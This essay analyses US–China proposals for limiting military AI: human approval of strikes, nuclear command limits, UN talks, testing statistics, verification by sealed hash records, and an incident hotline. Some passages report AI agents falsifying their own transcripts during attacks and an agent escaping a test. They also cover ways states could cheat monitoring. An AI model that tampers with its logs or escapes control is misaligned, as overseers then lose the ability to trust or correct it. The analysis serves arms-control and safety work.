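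Sisson sees no reason to trust any one method more than the others, but does not think this excuses inaction. Kahl suggests looking for steps that both countries would find worthwhile whatever their priorities. One is a pledge that a human must authorize any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, such as when fighters intercept a patrol aircraft or one ship follows another.

This pledge has a good chance of working in quiet times, because waiting for a human adds little risk when nobody expects an attack. It would be harder to keep in a strait where tensions are high. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because the crew may have only seconds to react. A captain who fears an attack will want to switch them on. The two governments would have to agree on when an encounter stops being routine.

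### Xiao Qian's reply

In a reply to Sisson, Xiao (2025) admires the effort but argues that the United States and China must first escape the spiral of mutual fear that the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. There is no binding treaty on AI and no authority above the two governments, and each doubts the other's intentions. Washington says its restrictions on chip exports protect national security, while Beijing sees them as an attempt to contain China's development.

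Xiao describes rebuilding basic trust as "the only viable path forward". On this view, even an expertly designed ranking of dangers would fail, because each government would ask which of its advantages the ranking was meant to take away.

Xiao is right that distrust limits what the two governments can agree on, but the Biden–Xi statement is evidence against making trust a condition for agreement. The presidents made it when the dispute over chips was already severe, and Xiao cites it as a valuable precedent. She also disagrees with Sisson less than it first seems, because she calls a technical discussion about ranking risks a constructive place to start. Such talks could produce some of the trust that a wider agreement would need.

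The two Chinese replies use "red lines" in different senses. Xiao wants the countries to mark off sensitive areas in which they cannot cooperate, and then to stop expanding those areas. Sun wants them to agree on which military uses of AI to prohibit. Nuclear command could be a red line in both senses, and the governments would then be unable to discuss the uses that Sun wants them to prohibit.

### Limits on cyberattacks and nuclear command

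The proposals Brookings published in September 2026 are more specific. According to The Straits Times, Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang wants explicit red lines to bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He would also protect critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

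All three limits would forbid an AI agent from breaking into a Chinese warning network without orders. If an American general ordered the break-in, Sisson's limit and Jiang's ban on autonomous attacks would allow it. Kahl's pledge would still forbid it, because the pledge covers any use of AI to interfere with nuclear command. None of the three would prevent human hackers from breaking in with ordinary software.

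Kahl's version offers more protection against nuclear war, since a president whose warning screens go dark is in danger whether a human or an AI ordered the attack. The argument for the narrower limits is that governments may accept them. Armed forces prepare to attack an enemy's communications in wartime, and a general would give up much less by agreeing to make that decision personally than by agreeing never to attack them.

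It also matters what counts as starting an attack. An officer might order an agent to protect a fleet, and the agent might decide to disable a satellite. Unless the officer has approved that target, they have authority over the attack only in name. The officer may also not know what the target is used for. Sun points out that many missiles, bombers and communications satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and that separating the two roles may be impractical or even counterproductive.

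A government could avoid attacking a rival's nuclear networks by mistake if it knew which ones they were. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. A list of buildings is fairly safe to share because satellites can already see most of them, but an attacker could use a list of the computers that carry launch orders to find them.

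A limit that covers only nuclear networks and important infrastructure might not have stopped the imagined exchange over Taiwan either, because the American program had no indication that the hijacked server also carried military radar data. A broader rule, requiring a human to approve every attack on a computer outside one's own network, would have stopped it. Armed forces are likely to resist such a rule because it would also slow defenders down.

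### AI inside nuclear systems

Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in NC3 is unrealistic. The Pentagon's work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity, which Scharre and Depp mention, supports this view. A government that uses AI to find intruders in its launch network would be reluctant to remove it to comply with a treaty.

Yang reports in *'Machine warfare is coming'*, however, that Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, told an audience at Tsinghua that countries broadly agree nuclear command and control should remain strictly outside the reach of AI. There is broad support for keeping the launch decision human, but the American cybersecurity work shows that at least one nuclear power does not accept that AI should be excluded from nuclear command and control entirely.

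Sun would instead break nuclear systems and possible conflicts into separate steps and look for the risks in each. A program that searches a command computer for malicious software can't launch anything, but a false alarm might lead it to disconnect the computer at a critical moment. A program that drafts the warning a president reads could do more damage with a single wrong sentence. The two governments might let AI search for malicious software if an officer can quickly reconnect the computer, and require officers to check the original data behind any warning AI drafts.

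Sun also wants other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, to adopt the 2024 principle. Britain and France have already promised human control in broader terms than the Lima statement, so Russia's agreement would matter most. Sun suggests extending the principle to other weapons important for deterrence, but leaves defining them to further talks. He believes President Trump's wish to be seen as a peacemaker makes this easier. But Trump has also warned that broad restraints on AI could give China an advantage, so his support is far from certain.

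### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026.

He did not get one. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 with a decision to continue work for two more years. A group of government experts will draw up an instrument and recommend whether to make it legally binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026). The experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference but had not settled its legal status (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

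Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that campaigners blamed major military powers, including Russia and the United States, for resisting stronger language. The convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block the rest. In October, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

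Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and noted that a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants governments to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts now have a mandate to write an instrument instead of only discussing one, but governments may still decide not to make it binding even if the experts finish on time in 2028.

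Even a binding agreement would leave much of the risk of catastrophe unaddressed. The convention covers conventional weapons, so an agreement under it would not regulate AI in nuclear warning systems. An agreement limited to weapons that attack without human intervention would not cover those whose operators approve a target in 20 seconds. The talks are also mainly about protecting civilians and soldiers under the laws of war, but two fleets of armed drone boats could start a war by firing at each other without breaking those laws.

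### Summits and declarations

Other international efforts have produced principles without legal force. In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain. China and the United States both endorsed the general call to action from the first summit in The Hague. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed text, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the text, and neither China nor the United States was among them. The change of government in Washington probably explains part of this decline in support.

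The United States has also launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, while China has published a position paper on regulating military applications of AI and wants to write rules through the UN. Qi finds the two approaches compatible in spirit. Both call for safe systems and respect for international law, but neither specifies how much information the person approving a strike must have.

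Geiss considers a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now. He has suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and hopes the United States and China will take it up. This could be easier to agree on than a ban on a whole class of weapons, because governments would be giving up something they don't yet have. The thresholds would have to be clear enough for both governments to know when either was about to cross one.

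### Limits set by a developer

Companies that build AI models can also try to decide which military decisions stay with humans. Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. On 3 March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, used two laws to bar Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

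Anthropic challenged both decisions in court. In August a federal court in California ruled that Hegseth had misused one of the laws and unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the ban under the other law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person". The appeals court also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

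The Pentagon argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. It had evidence that Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had claimed a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The majority found the concern reasonable even if Anthropic had no hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malice. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

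The Pentagon's worry is serious, because a model that refuses when an operator has 20 seconds and depends on its answer could leave a ship undefended. But this is mainly an argument against limits that take effect without warning. If a contract rules out fully autonomous weapons from the start, commanders can plan around the restriction and buy other software for the excluded tasks.

Deciding who should set the limit is harder. Anthropic's limit was stricter than American policy, because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review. The government can fairly object that voters did not choose the company to make defence policy. The company can reply that its engineers know how often the model makes mistakes, and that no one should have to sell a product for a use they consider unsafe.

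A company's refusal is a weak safeguard against catastrophe. The Pentagon can buy models from a competitor that accepts any lawful use, and a US government contract does not bind Chinese developers. A rule in the directive would apply to every American supplier, and the United States could offer to adopt one if China did the same.

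## Testing military AI and verifying limits on it

Suppose the United States and China both promised that a human would approve every strike by an armed drone. Each government would have to make sure its own software was safe enough to use and convince its rival that it was keeping the promise. An American admiral can read the Navy's test reports, question the engineers and order another trial, while a Chinese admiral may be able to see only that a drone has taken off. Sharing the test reports would help, but China would also learn from them when the drone is likely to fail.

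### Three million clean trials

Let p be the chance that a targeting program makes a dangerous error on any one decision. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the error rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 error-free trials, testers can rule out error rates above about 1 in 100. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million error-free trials, or about 4.7 million trials if the program makes one error.

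| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Errors at that rate, with 1,000 decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Ten a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | One every ten days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | One every 2.7 years |

One error every ten days may be tolerable in a program that sorts supply requests, but not in one that tells an air-defence crew which aircraft to shoot down.

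Three million live trials would take almost six years at one a minute, day and night. Engineers therefore run most trials in simulation, where they can do thousands at once. The results then give an upper bound only on how often the program fails in the simulator.

Civil aviation regulators set an even stricter standard, expecting failures that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer could fly enough test hours to show this, so engineers argue from the design. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. This reasoning is hard to apply to a large neural network, which does not divide into parts with well-understood, independent failures.

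### Why war breaks the calculation

The 3/n rule holds only if the trials resemble the decisions the program will make later. Suppose a program passes three million trials, but 1% of its decisions in a war involve something the testers never tried, such as a new jammer or refugees' cars among army trucks. If it errs in a tenth of those cases, its overall error rate is at least 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times the rate the tests seemed to rule out. Another three million trials of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

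An enemy also looks for cases that the program gets wrong. If soldiers find a paint pattern that always fools it, they will paint every truck that way. Testers can try to find such tricks first by attacking the program themselves, but they can't infer an error rate from finding none, because the enemy may be more inventive.

Updates also make testing harder, because a retrained model may fail in new ways and its earlier trials then provide little evidence of how it will behave. In Ukraine, both sides have changed their drones and jammers within weeks, which leaves little time to repeat the trials.

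Some systems are hard to test even in peacetime. To show from experience that a missile-warning system raises a false alarm on fewer than one day in 10,000, its operators would need to run it for 30,000 days (about 82 years) without a false alarm.

Testing can therefore reveal flaws in a system much more easily than it can prove that the system is safe in war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends monitoring systems after deployment as well. For high-risk uses such as military decision support, it also recommends independent review, audit logs and human-factors testing, which examines how people use a system. Human-factors testing matters because an operator who approves everything adds no protection, however well the software performs by itself.

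### A 75% safety level

Even a perfect measurement would not settle how many errors are acceptable. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* reports that this question came up at unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. A former senior US official recalled a Chinese official saying something like "we need a 75% safety level". The Americans asked whether he would accept a 25% risk of an accident. He asked in reply how much harm that would do, and suggested "One dead American?"

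The former official, who spoke anonymously, said the man might have been joking. One person's memory of a possible joke is poor evidence of Chinese policy, but it suggests that the two sides had no shared standard, since the Americans were shocked and nobody could point to an agreed figure.

The 75% also has little meaning without a unit. If a quarter of decisions led to accidents, a system that made 1,000 decisions a day would have 250 accidents a day. A 25% chance of an accident over a weapon's 30-year service life would be a risk of about 1% a year. A shared standard would have to define an accident, specify whether the rate applies to a decision, a mission or a year, and set the confidence that testers must reach.

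Governments may have good reasons to accept different error rates. A country that expects heavy missile attacks may tolerate more mistakes from its air defences. But when an American drone makes an error near Taiwan, some of the victims may be Chinese, and China had no say in the error rate the Pentagon accepted.

The participants in these talks also worked on guidelines for testing. In one exercise, a weapon killed another country's pilot because of an algorithmic error. The participants concluded that nobody would believe this explanation unless the country responsible had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency. By this reasoning, if an accident happens despite thorough testing, the testing can still help to prevent a war.

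### Fewer people to check the tests

Testing also takes time that armed forces may not want to spend. A captain whose ship is under attack might reasonably prefer an interceptor that goes wrong once in a hundred launches to a more reliable one next year. Rivalry creates similar pressure before fighting starts, because each side fears the other will have the weapon first.

In May 2025 Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains that such testing assesses whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specifications. The staff was to fall from 94 to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth wrote that some of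 the office's work hindered the department's ability to "rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems to the warfighter".

A year later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, examined the effects of the cuts. They had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee tests of the 173 weapon programmes on its 2025 oversight list. The remaining officers had to take on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. They told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also worried that the armed services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests.

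GAO's summary covers weapons in general rather than AI, and it does not link the cuts to any accident. Former officials told Defense One (2025) that the cuts might make the office's second opinions worse without affecting safety. The individual services still run their own tests, but they also want the weapons, and the central office exists partly to check their work. Hegseth gave speed and cost as his reasons, not a war, and a war would make speed seem even more important.

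### Why inspectors cannot count software

A rival can't rely on a government's own tests, so arms control treaties have usually limited things that inspectors can see or measure. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was a difficult case because it banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that experts developed a detector to distinguish the two by the neutrons from their warheads. Trained experts from either country could check the measurement. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable method for AI. Research into how neural networks work has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

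The same drone can fire with or without human approval, depending on its software. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) argues that armed forces would consider inspections of that software far too intrusive. Even if they allowed one, engineers could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left. Nobody could therefore confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack by itself.

In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) suggests taking a digital fingerprint of the inspected code so that inspectors could detect later changes. This would help, but inspectors would still need to know that the fingerprint came from the code running on the drone.

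A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to verify, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and attachment points under the wings. Altmann thinks it is too late for such a ban, since about 40 countries already have armed drones.

In his reply to Sisson, Colin Kahl describes a "double-distinguishability problem". Military AI is hard to distinguish from civilian AI, and a drone or satellite that uses AI is hard to distinguish from one that does not. If a treaty permitted twenty autonomous drones and a thousand remotely controlled ones, inspectors would see 1,020 drones that look alike.

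### Records sealed at the time of an attack

Altmann and Mark Gubrud proposed in 2013 to check attacks after they happen. Altmann's version of the scheme works as follows.

1. During an attack, the control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander. The weapon separately records when it fired.
2. A computer turns each record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody can work out the record from the hash.
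3. The control station sends its hash to the weapon immediately after the attack, which shows that the two were in contact. Both store their hashes with the time.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the hashes, while the armed forces keep the records.
5. Months later, the inspectors choose some attacks, at random or because they are suspicious, and ask for the records. They compute the hashes again, and if these match, nobody has changed the records since the attack.

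The scheme would show whether an operator ordered the attacks that inspectors examined. The hashes reveal little beyond the number and times of attacks, but the full records could reveal how good the drone's cameras are and how its crew chooses targets. Altmann expects the delay to keep the records from influencing the fighting. However, a camera may stay in service for twenty years, so information about its quality could still be sensitive after the delay.

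Armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks, and software for computing hashes is widely used. But the complete scheme still needed development and testing in 2024, when Altmann called for systematic research on how states might cheat.

A state could cheat by sealing a false record, since a hash can reveal later changes to a record but can't show that it was true to begin with. For example, the state could film an operator at a console while the drone chose its own target. It could also leave an attack out of the records, though inspectors might catch the omission if they knew about the attack from another source.

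Even a genuine record can show only that an operator pressed a button after 20 seconds, not whether the operator thought about the target. Ships' automatic guns would need an exemption. ICRAC (2018), a group of scholars and campaigners, would let such weapons fire automatically only when a human has no time to react, and never at people. The records would then also have to show that a human had no time to react.

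Sealed records could be useful for AI agents too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 had found ways to falsify their own transcripts. If a separate computer had hashed each entry as it was written and stored the hashes, investigators could have detected any later change.

### Inspecting procedures

Kahl suggests that the United States and China exchange documents on how they test AI for reconnaissance, command and weapons, without sharing the code. China could learn who must approve an American system, how testers simulate jamming and whether a retrained model must pass its tests again. Governments could go further and let foreign officers observe exercises or visit bases, as European agreements on conventional forces have provided for. Altmann suggests that they also exchange photographs and dimensions of remotely controlled weapons.

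Of the four approaches discussed here, this one needs the least new technology. An exchange of documents could begin as soon as both governments agreed to it. How much secret information it exposes depends on how detailed the documents are. A general principle reveals almost nothing, while a list of failed tests would show an enemy which conditions to create to make a system fail. CNAS (2022) notes more generally that transparency can expose a state's own weaknesses.

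But a procedure on paper may differ from what soldiers do. Foreign observers who watch a crew approve every shot learn only that the crew did so that day. Sun Chenghao argues in his reply to Sisson that claiming to have human control is not enough, because the control must be demonstrably real. Exchanging procedures can't demonstrate that on its own, but inspectors would learn from it what a sealed record should contain.

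Some of the information is already public. Anyone in Beijing can read on GAO's website that the Pentagon's testing office is overstretched.

### Monitoring computing hardware

Other proposals concern the training of large AI models rather than their use in weapons. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity, so it is easier to detect than a software update. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Laboratories and data centres would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare these with inventories of chips.

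This could reveal a large training run before the model was finished. It would provide almost no evidence of whether a human has to approve a drone's attack, because the small models that recognise targets need far fewer chips. It therefore suits an agreement meant to prevent surprise in the race for more capable AI, but does little to verify limits on weapons.

Daley warns that the records could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which facilities do national-security work, and how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could store the data and learn more from it later with better AI. Daley wants monitoring systems that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what the monitors collected. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but whether the approach would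 work against a hostile state is still unknown.

Two overviews also suggest that the field is at an early stage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, finds that researchers have not yet examined many implementation questions in detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade the monitors.

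A limit based on computing power also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, developers could reach today's capability in three years with an eighth of the computation, perhaps well below the threshold for a declaration. Models can also gain abilities without a new training run when people give them more computation during use.

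### Intelligence and captured drones

A country can also collect evidence without its rival's permission. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) describes evidence that could suggest drones are choosing their own targets. A drone may react faster than any human could, or hundreds of drones may adapt to events together in ways that human operators would find very difficult to coordinate. Spies may also intercept orders or discussions about using autonomous weapons.

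Drones shot down in battle provide more evidence, because investigators can recover their flight logs and video and examine their electronics. If a drone has no means of receiving commands from an operator, it almost certainly attacked autonomously. Kallenborn also thinks the absence of a specialised AI chip would be strong evidence that a drone isn't autonomous. That seems too confident, because a simple targeting program can run on an ordinary processor, and he mentions hobbyists with basic programming skills who have built autonomous paintball guns.

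Forensic investigators already trace the parts of captured drones, but Kallenborn calls for more research into how to tell whether a drone was autonomous. This can be hard because military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. A UN report in 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya, but the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it that way. As in this case, outsiders may be able to establish little about how a drone was used, even after it has been in combat.

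Unlike inspections, intelligence doesn't require the accused country to reveal secrets voluntarily, but the accuser may have to reveal an intercepted message or a spy to convince anyone else. Intelligence is also weakest in peacetime, when there are few attacks to observe and no wrecks to examine.

Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, propose combining sealed records with routine inspections and national intelligence. The combination is stronger than any single method. For example, if satellite images show an attack for which the state has sealed no record, inspectors have a reason to ask questions.

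### How much certainty is enough

Mittelsteadt quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who considered verification effective if it detected a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. Hardware monitoring might pass this test because training a large model can take months. Sealed records fail it for a surprise attack, because inspectors would see them long after a fleet had benefited from firing without human approval. The records could still deter a government that expects to face sanctions afterwards.

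How much remaining doubt to accept is a political decision. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but Daley points out that neither government took its number from their calculations. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

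Daley fears that AI will make such disputes worse. If a country restricts what monitors can see because it fears spying, its rival becomes less certain that the country is complying. The rival's legislators may then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI tools for analysing the data can help monitors detect cheating, but they can also increase how much monitors learn by accident.

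The United States, the Soviet Union and other countries later found a partial way around this problem. A group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear tests, working on many of them before governments agreed on a comprehensive ban. Daley recommends a similar effort for AI, but in much shorter cycles. Experts could start by trying to cheat a sealed-record system for drones. This exercise would cost little and wouldn't commit either government to a treaty.

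### Promises that nobody can check

Some limits may be worth having even without verification. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends "parallel" steps, an idea from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each country would test its AI and adopt safeguards for its own reasons, whether or not the other did the same. The two would then compare what they had learned. Kahl likewise looks for measures that neither government would regret even if verifiable agreements proved too difficult.

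*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view, that an agreement is only as strong as the ability to verify it. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* argues that Western limits based on meaningful human control are strategically defensible only with verifiable international commitments, because otherwise the West would bear the burden alone.

AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, found that the most durable verification systems arose when undetected cheating could have threatened rivals' survival and they had no other way to detect it. Agreements without such a system have a mixed record. CNAS reports that the ban on permanently blinding lasers has worked remarkably well, while limits on submarine warfare and the bombing of cities failed. Armies lose little by giving up blinding lasers because they have many other ways to fight soldiers,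 whereas governments in the world wars thought that submarines and bombers might decide the outcome.

The most serious failure concerned biological weapons. The 1972 convention that banned them had no formal system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly developed them until defectors exposed the programme, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts. The first major defector reached Britain in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect, which was far too late by Nitze's test. The Soviet violation was dangerous, but it did not make it a mistake for the United States to have renounced its own biological weapons. The United States had done so in 1969, before the convention existed, because it saw little military value in them and had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

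A limit depends less on verification if a government would keep it even knowing that its rival was breaking it. This is probably true of limits on letting software decide to launch nuclear weapons. If China let software launch its missiles, the United States would be in more danger, but it wouldn't become safer by doing the same. The Biden–Xi statement can therefore do some good without inspectors, although it gives each government little reassurance about what the other is doing.

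An unverified promise to wait for approval before firing would probably not hold in a fast battle at sea. A fleet that waits 20 seconds for approval may lose to one that fires immediately. If each side suspects that the other will switch to automatic fire, both have a reason to switch first. The promise could even make the crisis worse, because a fleet that discovered the other had switched might see this as preparation for an attack.

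A promise not to break into a rival's nuclear command networks falls between these cases. The rival can look for intruders in its own computers without inspecting anyone else's. But it may miss a careful intruder or be unable to tell who sent one it finds.

Fear of a bad reputation may also discourage violations. AMC Insights argues that the 2008 ban on cluster munitions has damaged the reputations of countries that use them. But Russia and Ukraine have both used these weapons in their war, and Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025 because it feared a Russian attack. If a government thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will prove it broke a promise, the penalty would have to be more than ten times the benefit to deter it. A government that fears losing a war is unlikely to care that much about its reputation.

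## Reporting incidents and talking in a crisis

A government that finds an intruder in its power grid can disconnect the affected computers without knowing who is responsible. But before it retaliates, it needs to know whether anyone ordered the intrusion. The people who know may be engineers at a company in a rival country who have just noticed that one of their AI agents has escaped from a test. If their warning reaches the right officials in time, the two governments may be able to treat the intrusion as an accident.

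Governments that distrust each other may have little time to tell an accident from an attack, Xiao Qian warns in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). War on the Rocks (2026) mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran. Asking the other government is one way to check such a report.

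A notification of this kind is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces the chance of misreading a rival. Such measures generally rely on transparency, notification and monitoring, according to CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). Unlike arms control, they do not limit weapons, and they usually lack inspectors or penalties. This makes them weaker, but easier to agree on when neither government wants to slow its work on AI.

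### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The July 2026 Brookings commentary attributes the poor result to mismatched delegations. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion shifted towards politics and trade.

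According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Chinese state radio called the exchange professional and constructive but added that Beijing had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. China would probably have raised that complaint even if the delegations had been better matched, since its engineers need advanced chips too.

The official talks then stopped for more than two years, although Biden and Xi agreed during that time that humans should control decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Brookings traces the revival of the talks to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave selected organisations access to strengthen their defences. None of them was Chinese, and the company refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

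Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a protocol on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state groups. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue".

The first session took place in September as part of trade consultations in New York, where Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the teams. The Americans proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), Bessent said the formal channel would include an emergency hotline. He also named runaway agents among the main risks.

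Trump and Xi endorsed the idea at the White House a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two governments' accounts, which differ as follows.

| | American text, 25 September | Chinese text, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
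| Purpose of the channel | SI incidents | AI incidents |

CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's statement that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text, however, kept "AI". If "super intelligence" had its usual meaning, the channel as the White House described it would not cover a faulty drone or a misbehaving agent. Trump clearly uses the term for AI in general, so the difference should do little harm unless an official later uses it as an excuse not to report an incident.

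Neither text defines an incident, which is a larger problem. The White House also did not say when the channel would start or what information the two sides would exchange, as the Greek publication InfoCom noted. In its own account of the leaders' meeting, China added that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should jointly prevent its misuse.

China's foreign ministry announced on 26 September that China and the United States would also speed up work on a memorandum about military crisis communication. American and Chinese defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on the subject in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News's *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The Pentagon announced no specific agreements. Finance and trade officials are therefore leading the work on AI incidents while defence officials discuss military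 crises, though an incident such as an AI agent disabling a naval radar would concern both groups.

### The meetings of November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

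Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said in the interview that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. A program that chose and attacked a single truck without human involvement would break the broader version but perhaps not the narrower one. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* observes that it is also unclear whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike.

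Neither government included this agreement in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Without a shared text, a Chinese officer cannot know which of Bessent's two versions China supposedly accepted.

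Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had scheduled the next session of the AI dialogue for 27 November. The session's outcome is unconfirmed. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the talks move on to what developers must do before they release a system, although the incident channel still had no published rules.

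### What counts as an incident

Melanie Sisson told VOA that incidents fall into two classes: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. An agent that escapes from a hacking test belongs to the first class. But AI also goes wrong outside research, as when a naval drone misidentifies a fishing boat, so a channel should cover accidents in ordinary civilian and military use too.

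A government is unlikely to report an attack it ordered, so for deliberate attacks the channel is more useful when a third party is responsible. For example, if American officials learned that criminals were using an American model to attack Chinese banks, they could warn China before it blamed the United States.

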